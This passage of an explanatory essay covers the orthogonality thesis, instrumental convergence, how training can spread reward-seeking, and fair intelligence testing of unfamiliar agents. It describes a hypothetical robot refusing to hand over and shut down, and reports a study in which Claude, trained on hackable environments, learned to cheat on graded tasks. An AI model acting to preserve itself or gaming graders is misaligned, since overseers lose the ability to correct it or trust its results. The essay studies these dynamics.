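Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity or copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The sequence 15, 20, 25 fits the second explanation well, since a system trained to predict text would naturally continue it. The reward was only text in the model's input and did not change its weights, so the experiment tested whether models can follow a homeostatic instruction for many steps, not how they would behave if training had given them a homeostatic drive. Both models are small and old, and the paper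 gives examples of failures instead of overall failure rates.

A designer can also put the homeostatic mechanism outside the model. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a program that scores a conversation for emotional intensity, positive or negative tone, and repetition, and instructs the model to respond more steadily when needed. Sharma tested it on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and had all four models judge each model's answers. Answers given with the program were significantly calmer in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and judge. The three exceptions all involved one model that was already near the maximum calmness score. Sharma developed the program, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even if it works as described, only the program has a set point, and the model could behave quite differently without it.

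## Whether general intelligence limits what an agent can want

The robot in the four-room building needed no more skill to look for meals than to look for facts or darkness. Changing its motivation changed where it went, but not how well it could plan. This might not be true of much more capable agents. General intelligence could rule out some goals, for instance if any sufficiently clever agent would see that counting grains of sand is pointless. It could also require others, such as staying alive.

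In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*, and used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. If the thesis is right, an agent far more intelligent than any person could care only about the number of grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

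Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power to use it in decisions. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He also excludes goals so unwieldy that the agent would need twenty years to check what it wanted, but he allows impossible ones. An agent could spend its whole existence trying to disprove a basic rule of logic, and mathematicians have occasionally tried to show that classical logic is inconsistent.

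People use the orthogonality thesis to support three claims that need different evidence: that intelligent agents with strange goals are possible, that they are no harder to build than agents with familiar goals, and that training is likely to produce them. Novels without the letter *e* show how these claims differ. People have written such novels, so they are possible, but they are harder to write than ordinary novels, and a novel picked at random in a bookshop is unlikely to be one.

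Bostrom's thesis is only about which goals an intelligent agent could have. He says explicitly that it does not imply that giving an agent a chosen goal would be easy. He also thinks a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong first argues that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. He starts with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but its method is the same whatever the reward is. Armstrong then imagines giving an agent like this a goal and asking it to design the machine that would best achieve that goal with realistic computing power. He argues that the result would be an intelligent agent that could exist in our world.

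Anyone who thinks general intelligence limits what an agent can want has to believe that for some goal, no efficient agent is possible. Evolution could never produce one, and no system of rewards could train one. A society that badly wanted to design one would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. Armstrong finds this extraordinary, and it is hard to think of a goal for which it would be true.

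The thought experiment is weaker than the challenge, though, because if no intelligent machine could have a certain goal, AIXI would design the best unintelligent one. Rewards also differ from goals, as the robot that covered its fuel gauge shows, so an agent like AIXI that can be given any reward can't necessarily be given any goal. Armstrong's first step makes the possibility claim very plausible but doesn't quite prove it.

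In his second step, Armstrong argues that if people could build human-level AI at all, they could build it with an extremely wide range of goals. Some designs have a separate *utility function*, a formula that scores outcomes, which a designer could replace without changing the rest. Human goals also vary enormously, and Armstrong thinks it reasonable to assume that developers could give an AI any goal a human has had. They could then combine or modify algorithms to produce goals that no human has had.

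This is evidence that developers could build agents with many different goals, but not that every goal would be equally easy to give them. Armstrong says that his results do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build. A language model has no separate formula to replace. His argument from human variety also assumes that developers make early designs as similar to humans as they can, so it is less convincing for an agent with unfamiliar senses. For example, developers might find it very hard to give pride or embarrassment to an agent that has only received radio signals.

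The third step extends the conclusion to any superintelligent agent that people could build, directly or by building something that builds it. This is still a claim about what is feasible. Armstrong expects real developers to use particular methods and aim at a narrow range of goals, so he regards the thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. None of his three steps shows which goals training is likely to produce.

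### Whether intelligence leads to morality

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover how it ought to behave and then behave that way. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who drew on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth reasoned that every agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them, and that it would be inconsistent if it denied other agents the same right.

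The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A sand-counting agent could want the freedom to count without believing that anyone owed it that freedom. It could then ignore the freedom of others without contradicting itself.

Bostrom replies more generally that an agent could be excellent at planning yet lack the ability to understand moral facts, even if such facts exist and everyone who fully understands them is motivated to follow them. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan perfectly well, and might be very good at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. An agent might also understand the moral facts but have another desire strong enough to override any motivation to follow them.

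Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017) offers a version of the objection that does not depend on moral facts. He argues that a superintelligent agent that has to learn a complex final goal must reason about what that goal is. It would also see especially clearly that no sharp line separates one agent's goals from another's. Its reasoning about its own goals could therefore become ethical reasoning, in which other agents' goals count too.

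Petersen's argument is relevant to an agent that has to infer what its developers wanted. It does not apply to one with a simple and definite goal, such as the sand-counter, which has nothing to work out. Suppose a heating robot is unsure whether its builder wanted a warm pipe or a warm room. The builder's wishes are evidence about the robot's own goal, so the robot has a reason to find them out. The neighbours' wishes are evidence only if the builder cared about the neighbours. Learning a goal from people can therefore make an agent attentive to those people without making it care about everyone. Petersen gives a reason to hope that some ways of building agents would produce ethical ones, but this does not rule out highly intelligent agents that are not ethical at all.

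Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that the argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom's thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. The fear that AI will surpass people and escape their control, they argue, depends on *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals as well as pursue them. An argument whose premises use the same word in different senses is invalid.

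They are right that "intelligence" has to mean the same thing throughout. But an agent that never questioned its final goal would still be generally intelligent in the sense used here if it could achieve goals across a wide range of new situations, and it could be hard to control. An agent can also think about its goals without any moral insight. Bostrom describes several instrumental reasons for an agent to change a final goal. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes too much memory for how little it is likely to matter.

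Müller and Cannon could reply that this is still calculation about how to achieve existing goals, and that real reflection would question all of those goals. But an agent needs some standard for rejecting a goal. If the standard comes from its other goals, agents that start with different goals may reflect equally well and still disagree. If the standard is one that every intelligent agent must accept, the objection depends on the same moral truths as Kornai's.

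### Built-in and derived self-preservation

A different objection is that general intelligence requires certain motives, whatever else the agent wants. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that an agent without curiosity, a sense of self-preservation and a need to achieve its own goals could not succeed in a complex and dangerous world. He thinks every generally intelligent agent has a hierarchy of drives, in which a few basic ones, notably self-preservation, produce more specific ones such as avoiding risk. He does not require the agent to resemble a person in other ways, and says there are infinitely many ways for different agents to be generally intelligent in different environments.

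The claim that general intelligence limits what an agent can want is partly true by definition. Minai defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment creatively, on its own behalf, in almost every situation it meets there. An agent with no interests of its own therefore cannot qualify, however many problems it can solve for others. Evidence could refute his further claim that an agent without these drives would fail.

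Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work suggests that an agent could behave as if it had some of these drives without anyone building them in. He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. An agent whose goal extends into the future has a reason to keep itself running if it can do more for that goal by being there. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal, since its future self would otherwise work towards something else.

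Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, for example, but most file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans.

For example, suppose a robot's only final goal is that a complete map of a cave reaches the surface. Halfway through, the chance of success is 0.9 if the robot keeps running and 0.2 if it breaks down, since someone else might finish the map. Continuing to run adds 0.7 to the chance of success, so the robot will stay out of deep water and look after its battery even though it places no value on its own survival.

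A robot whose only goal is to get a finished map to the surface can have a reason to shut down. This happens if a better robot arrives that would be more likely to finish the map, with a 0.95 chance, if the first robot gave it the data and shut down. Once the map has reached the surface, the goal is achieved whether or not the first robot is running, so that robot has no reason to avoid a falling rock.

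A robot with built-in self-preservation would behave differently in both cases. If it values being switched on at an extra 0.1, carrying on scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and handing over scores 0.95, so it will refuse to hand over. It will also avoid the rock after its work is finished. The two robots behave alike while the map is half done and there is no replacement, so watching them then would not show which one values survival for its own sake.

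How much reason an agent has to acquire resources also depends on its goal. For a robot that wants to make one map, a second battery might greatly improve the chance of finishing, while a twentieth would add almost nothing. A robot that wanted to make as many maps as possible could always use more batteries. But even the robot that wants only one map might keep collecting them to raise its chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, unless collecting them used up time or risked something else it wanted.

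These examples refute the strongest reading of Minai's claim. A capable planner can protect itself when this is useful without having a drive to do so, and some agents hardly need to protect themselves. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself, so the survival of any particular copy may matter little to it. Developers can also keep an agent running and repair it when it fails. An agent with good backups faces much less danger than an animal does.

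Minai's claim is more plausible for agents that are still learning. The robot can derive a reason to avoid deep water only if it knows what water would do to it. An animal that had to work this out for itself might drown first, so a built-in fear is useful even if a perfect planner would not need it. Curiosity is similar. The robot can calculate whether a side passage is worth exploring if it knows the passage might be a shortcut, but it can't calculate the value of discovering something it has never thought of. An agent that explored for its own sake might find such things more often.

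While an agent is developing, people can also make up for drives it lacks by choosing what it learns from and protecting it. At most, Minai's argument seems to imply that an agent that has to become intelligent alone, in a dangerous place, probably needs something like curiosity and fear. This requirement would restrict the motivations of a robot that had to learn on another planet much more than those of a system that learned in a data centre.

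### What training favours

Even if almost any goal is possible, training does not choose among goals at random. It makes some behaviour more common and some less, and the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology describes how. Suppose $s$ is 1 when a model's answer shows some trait and 0 when it does not, and $T_t$ is the share of answers that show the trait after $t$ steps of training. As *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, if each answer's trait score stays fixed, then

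$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s),$$

where $\omega_t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more than average.

For example, suppose that in 20% of its answers, a model thinks about how it will be scored. A step of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 on average, and the probability of the others by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share rises to 24%. The share rises as long as thinking about scores is more common in the answers that training reinforces, even if it didn't cause their success.

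*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulated training with a limited set of prompts and actions. Every run used the same rewards, and only the link between actions and the trait changed. The trait followed a different course from run to run even though reward followed the same one, so a graph of rising reward doesn't show which motives are spreading with it.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. More varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an online post that uses a mathematical toy model, hypothesizes that it makes an agent more likely to end up seeking reward.

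As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose an agent can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit that works only for that task or through a general strategy of working out what will be scored and doing that. Each habit starts out a thousand times as likely as the general strategy. Each round of training covers one kind of task and doubles the weight of both that task's habit and the general strategy, so the general strategy gains from every round. There are 20 rounds, divided equally among the tasks.

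| Kinds of task | Doublings for each habit | Doublings for the general strategy | Final odds, general strategy to habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | About 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | About 33 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | About 524 to 1 |

The toy model in *Physics of RL* is different but has a similar result. Even if reward-seeking starts out much less likely, it can still dominate with enough extra variety in training. A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that what the agent learns in one environment has to transfer to the others. If the agent in the table had to learn the general strategy separately for each task, the odds would stay at 1 to 1,000 however many tasks there were. The same comment suggests that reward-seeking might have a further advantage, because an agent that thinks explicitly about reward may find better ways to earn it, even if it is bad at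 this at first.

Like seeking reward, sincerely trying to do what the user asked works for many tasks, and it would also gain from every round. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* stresses that the result of training can depend heavily on which strategies a model tries first. In the example, if sincere effort starts out 100 times as likely as reward-seeking and both always succeed, it will still be 100 times as likely at the end. But if faulty scoring means that only reward-seeking succeeds in 7 of the 20 rounds, reward-seeking gains 7 extra doublings, a factor of 128, and overtakes sincere effort.

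Experiments with real models suggest that transfer is often partial. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of the company's model Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on all sorts of graded tasks, but the cheating spread only to situations that looked like a test. In evaluations that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things, though, when a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

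Good behaviour can spread too. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of deception. The tests measured behaviour, so they don't show whether the model acquired a new final goal or only a new habit. But they suggest that developers can influence which general traits their training spreads.

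Training is therefore unlikely to produce every possible goal equally often, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Developers who want an agent to cope with many situations will usually train it in many situations, and if the toy models are right, this favours motives that are useful in all of them. This link between intelligence and goals comes from the training method, so a different way of building an equally intelligent agent could favour other motives.

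An agent's senses affect which general motives are available to it. A language model trains on a lot of text about tests and examiners, so from early in training it can try to work out what will score well. An agent that receives only radio signals may have no representation of an examiner. Training could instead teach it a shortcut that works in all its environments and that people have no word for. Adding more environments would remove the shortcut only if the shortcut failed in some of the new ones.

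## Testing general intelligence in agents unlike humans

Suppose engineers build an agent that senses only radio signals and spends its time mapping their sources. People who take an intelligence test can read the questions and understand the instructions, and they usually want a good score. The radio agent might fail the same test because it lacks one of these abilities or the desire to do well, and its score would then be poor evidence about its intelligence. A tester also has to decide what the agent should be good at.

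Researchers have proposed very different standards for general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) adds up the reward an agent would earn in every environment a computer could simulate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) measures how efficiently an agent acquires new skills, given what it already knows. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares the agent with a well-educated adult. Minai defines general intelligence by how well an agent exploits its native environment.

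| Standard | What it assumes about senses | What it assumes about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over all environments | Any channel that carries symbols will do | The agent tries to maximise the tester's reward |
| Efficient learning of skills | The agent can take in puzzles that rely on human-like knowledge of objects, number and space | It tries to solve the tester's puzzles |
| Matching an educated adult | Sight and hearing count for two of ten abilities | It tries to answer the tester's questions |
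| Exploiting the native environment | The agent has whatever senses its environment calls for | It pursues interests of its own |

### Reward summed over every environment

Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. If $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, its universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

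where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight.

The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight so that, on average, agents gain from preferring simple explanations. In their example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and makes the fifth 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection has some force, because an IQ test that marks 10 as correct reflects what its designers expect and doesn't show that an agent will mostly meet simple environments.

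The measure handles narrow systems sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue would earn a lot of reward at chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so the measure gives it little weight. A basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would do a little better than chance in a great many simple environments, and Legg and Hutter conclude that it would outscore Deep Blue. An agent's observations could be pictures, radio signals or anything else that symbols can encode.

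The weights are a problem because they depend on program length, which depends on the language the program is written in, or more formally on the *reference machine* that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and agent B earns 0.3 and 1.0. If the environments' shortest programs are 2 and 3 bits long on one machine, they might be 3 and 2 bits long on another.

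| | First environment 2 bits, second 3 bits | First environment 3 bits, second 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.25 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 = 0.1625 |
| Agent B | 0.3/4 + 1.0/8 = 0.20 | 0.3/8 + 1.0/4 = 0.2875 |

A is more intelligent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine can lengthen a program by no more than the length of a translator between the two languages. This extra length matters little when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but here a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. The choice of machine can also bring back assumptions about the senses. A machine with a short command for drawing shapes would give more weight to environments full of pictures, and one with a short command for mixing frequencies would favour the radio agent.

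Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI does. But another reference machine gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever, leaving 0.001 for all other environments. On that machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. For any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the highest possible as one likes. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

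The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the ones behind their main results unnatural. But a natural machine is hard to define. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the results would then depend on the choice of standard machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a partial remedy for AIXI itself, making it explore more so that it can recover from bad starting assumptions. That would help the agent learn, but a tester would still need a way to weight the environments.

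Dropping the weights doesn't work either. A tester might then call one agent better than another only if it gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is worse than another in this sense when the test covers all computable environments, because for any agent that might seem worse, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes its rival.

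A practical test has to use a limited list of environments, since no program can calculate $K$ exactly in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a test from the definition. If the list is short, the tester can publish each result separately and show which weights would change the ranking. In the example, A leads whenever the first environment has more than four-sevenths of the total weight. Someone who expects to use an agent mostly in the second environment can look at the results for that environment instead of the total.

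### Standards that start from people

Chollet's measure is meant to prevent an agent from buying a high score with built-in knowledge or endless practice. Leaving out several weights, it averages the following over a set of tasks:

$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

For example, suppose two agents both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first started with prior knowledge of 0.5 and needed 0.1 of experience. The second started with 0.1 and needed 0.2. The first scores 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1 and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2, so the second is more intelligent on this measure even though it needed twice as much experience.

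In principle, a tester could apply this to any agent and any set of tasks, but Chollet argues that tests of general AI should use human intelligence as the benchmark and assume prior knowledge similar to a human's. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of coloured-grid puzzles that rely on knowledge people seem to have from very early in life, such as that the world contains objects. The radio agent might have no such knowledge. The formula would give it credit for starting with less, but an ordinary ARC score is only the share of puzzles solved.

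*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says this approach makes the benchmark hard to pass by accumulating training data, but warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The warning is especially relevant to an agent that has never had to deal with anything like a grid.

Hendrycks and colleagues more openly use humans as the standard. They say that AGI should match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks for two abilities and zero for another.

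The human theory covers more than these ten abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad ones, including visual, auditory, olfactory, tactile and kinesthetic abilities. Of these sensory abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only sight and hearing, so an agent that can process neither images nor sounds could score at most 80, and a skilled sense for radio would earn it no points. A person blind from birth could lose up to 10 points, which is a good reason not to treat 100 as the threshold for general intelligence.

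Human tests can also be too easy for machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) points out that relatively simple programs can pass some of them. People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, so a short test is informative about many abilities it leaves out. But a program written to continue number sequences may have no other abilities.

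Which abilities belong on the list depends partly on what people want from AI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of AGI includes such value judgements, and they use physical tasks as an example. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. The kitchen there is designed for people, so hands and eyes are a great advantage. The test suits a buyer who wants a kitchen robot, but failing it is weak evidence about what an agent could do elsewhere.

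### Standards that start from the agent

Minai's definition avoids the bias towards human surroundings because it is about how well an agent uses its own *affordances*, the possibilities for perception and action that an environment offers the agent given its senses and body. For example, a person can climb a staircase, but a robot on wheels can't.

This approach provides no common scale for comparing agents. Suppose one agent copes with 95% of the 20 kinds of situations in a cave, and another copes with 80% of the 10,000 kinds in a city. The first has the higher percentage, but few people would call it more general. Minai also expects agents to handle extremely novel situations, which may rule out the cave agent, but someone still has to decide which novel situations are fair. A tester would also need to know what counts as success for the agent, and Minai allows that even the agent may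 be unable to know what it seeks.

After reviewing six earlier definitions, Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, proposes defining intelligence in both people and machines as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. A simulated laundry task could test both parts. The tester asks a person and a robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then measures how wet the clothes end up.

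Measuring the two parts separately is a good idea, since an agent with no interest in laundry might still predict rain well. But Chen gives no rule for combining them. If one agent forecasts better and the other ends up with drier clothes, the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent. Chen also says a fair test gives everyone the same input, but this would be unfair to agents with different senses. A picture of dark clouds is useless to the radio agent, as is the radio noise from distant lightning to a person. A fair test would give them equivalent information in forms each can use.

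Chen is less convincing in arguing that commercial AI agents don't count as intelligent because they make no predictions without a prompt or have no benefit of their own to pursue. Chen reaches this conclusion by applying the definition, without running the proposed test. The conclusion also fits poorly with Chen's own account of benefit, in which an agent can gain by improving something else it values. Under that account, a laundry robot that works to keep clothes dry would seem to have a benefit of its own.

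### Agents that do not want the reward

A test score normally measures how well an agent does what the tester wants. Legg and Hutter chose reward to convey what the tester wants because many agents can't follow spoken instructions, and they compare it to training an animal with treats. Such training works only if the animal likes the treats. Chen mentions a child who dislikes marshmallows, in an experiment where children earn a second marshmallow by waiting, and a person who plays a puzzle game for enjoyment instead of points.

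Leike and Hutter's extreme case is an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the lowest intelligence score, but it is exactly as capable as AIXI, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns either agent into the other. If almost any level of ability can go with almost any goal, a low score alone can't show whether an agent lacks ability or has a different goal.

A tester can sometimes tell from an agent's scores whether it lacks an ability or has a different goal. Suppose an agent that senses radio waves chooses between two transmitters 20 times, and the tester rewards it for picking the one with the higher frequency. Guessing would earn about 10 rewards. An agent that can tell the frequencies apart but avoids the reward would earn none. Guessing would produce that score only about once in a million attempts, so a zero is strong evidence that the agent can tell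 the frequencies apart. An agent that prefers the louder transmitter is harder to recognise. If loudness is unrelated to frequency, it will earn about 10 rewards, and its score will look like guessing.

The agent would score 20 out of 20 if the tester rescored its choices by loudness. But a tester who tries a thousand rules has about a one in a thousand chance of finding one that fits 20 random choices perfectly, so the tester should check the rule on new choices.

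Researchers who work with animals usually try to prevent the problem by offering food that the species likes, testing the animal when it is hungry, and starting with an easy version of the task to see whether the animal will work for the reward at all. If the animal reliably does the easy version but fails the hard one, lack of interest is a less likely explanation for the failure.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) builds similar precautions into its *anytime test*, which is intended for any biological or artificial system. The test begins with simple environments and moves to more complex ones if the agent does well, or to simpler ones if it does badly. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a better estimate. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and random behaviour earns an average of zero, so a score clearly below zero suggests the agent is doing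 worse than chance. The agent can always still affect its later rewards, so one early mistake can't ruin the rest of an exercise. The tester can also choose a reward that suits the agent, such as food for an animal.

The anytime test has its own problems. Hernández Orallo and Dowe (2010) acknowledge in their slides that evaluation gets harder the less one knows about the examinee. A tester who knows little about an agent may not know what reward to offer it. Training the agent to want a new reward might solve this, but the test would then measure a different agent. The test's environments are another problem. In a 2011 comparison by the same research group, people did about as well as Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns by trial and error. This is good evidence that the environments missed much of what makes people generally intelligent.

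### How to make a comparison fair

An agent that wants the reward can still fail a test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) describes this using a distinction from linguistics and psychology between *competence*, an agent's underlying knowledge or ability, and *performance*, what it does when tested.

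Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. So they probably do expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

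To compare the radio agent with a person, a tester would first have to give both the same information in a form each can perceive. The agent could receive the raw signals while the person sees a map with signal strength as colour. A few very easy questions would show whether each can understand its version. The tester would also have to match the ways they can answer. Firestone notes that image classifiers often have to choose from a fixed list of labels while people can say whatever they like, and he suggests putting machine-like limits on people as well as human-like limits on machines.

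If the person reads an explanation of the task and the agent has to infer it from rewards, the person has an advantage. Either both should get an explanation they can understand, or both should have to work out the task themselves.

Practice is harder to equalise, because a person brings a lifetime of experience to the test. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of spotting pedestrians. A program may have learned only from its training images, while a driver also knows how pedestrians behave. But the driver, unlike the program, gets tired. The tester can give both the same number of practice trials, let people rest, and report what each had learned beforehand. Each also needs a suitable incentive, perhaps money for the person, and for the agent whatever signal it was built to pursue.

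Two agents with equal scores can still have different abilities. If each gets 80% of the answers right and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Suppose they actually agree on 84%, which is 16 points above 68% and half of the maximum possible excess. This suggests that the same questions are hard for both, perhaps because they use similar methods. Agreement near 68% would suggest that they solve the problems quite differently.

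People also tend to misread the results in predictable ways. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in a case study that using human vision as the reference point can bias the interpretation of an experiment. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes *anthropofabulation*, the bias of judging non-humans against an inflated idea of what people can do. Giving people the same test is an obvious precaution.

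### The same puzzles as text and as images

An experiment with ordinary AI models illustrates why the channel matters. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, with 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The models received every puzzle once as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for the colour of each cell, and once as an image, while people saw only the images. In some runs the models could also write and run Python programs.

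| | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

o3 would have seemed slightly better than people at these puzzles if it had been tested only with text, but very bad at them if tested only with images. Its trouble with images was partly basic, since the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Python helped because they could use it to analyse the picture.

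Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer and classified it as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. The numbers were arbitrary labels, but this rule fitted all the examples. It gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

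The text scores overestimated the models' grasp of the intended concepts. With text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. On images, the models understood more than their scores suggested. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

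The models' stated rules are reasonable evidence of how they solved the puzzles, since their answers followed those rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The human figure is less certain because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's correct answers, and nobody had collected rules for wrong answers.

Comparing 27% with 7% is also unfair in Firestone's sense, because people never saw the colour numbers and so couldn't use them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they worked from the text, which they say nobody has tested. For an agent that receives only numbers, their order is as real a feature of the puzzle as position is for a person, but it is a poor basis for a rule because it doesn't carry over to new cases. A tester could check whether an agent relies on numerical order by renumbering the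 colours throughout a puzzle. An agent that relies on shapes should give the same answer in the new numbers, while one that relies on numerical order often won't. This would test how well the agent generalises without requiring it to think in human concepts.

These three models are well over a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A slightly later study, *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), helps to explain the effect of the format. It splits each ARC puzzle into two steps, finding the rule and applying it. When o4-mini used text for both steps, it solved 42.5% of the puzzles. When it found the rule using images and applied it using text, it solved 45.5%. When it used images for both steps, its score fell to 25.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern.

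Images made the model slightly better at seeing the overall pattern but much worse at placing individual cells. A single channel may therefore not be enough for a whole test. A tester could offer an unfamiliar agent several formats at each stage and look at the best result.

### Tests without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the benchmark, is a set of turn-based games that use no language and come without instructions (Chollet, 2026). The agent has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and win in as few actions as possible. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without prior knowledge of them. In March 2026 every leading AI model scored below 1%.

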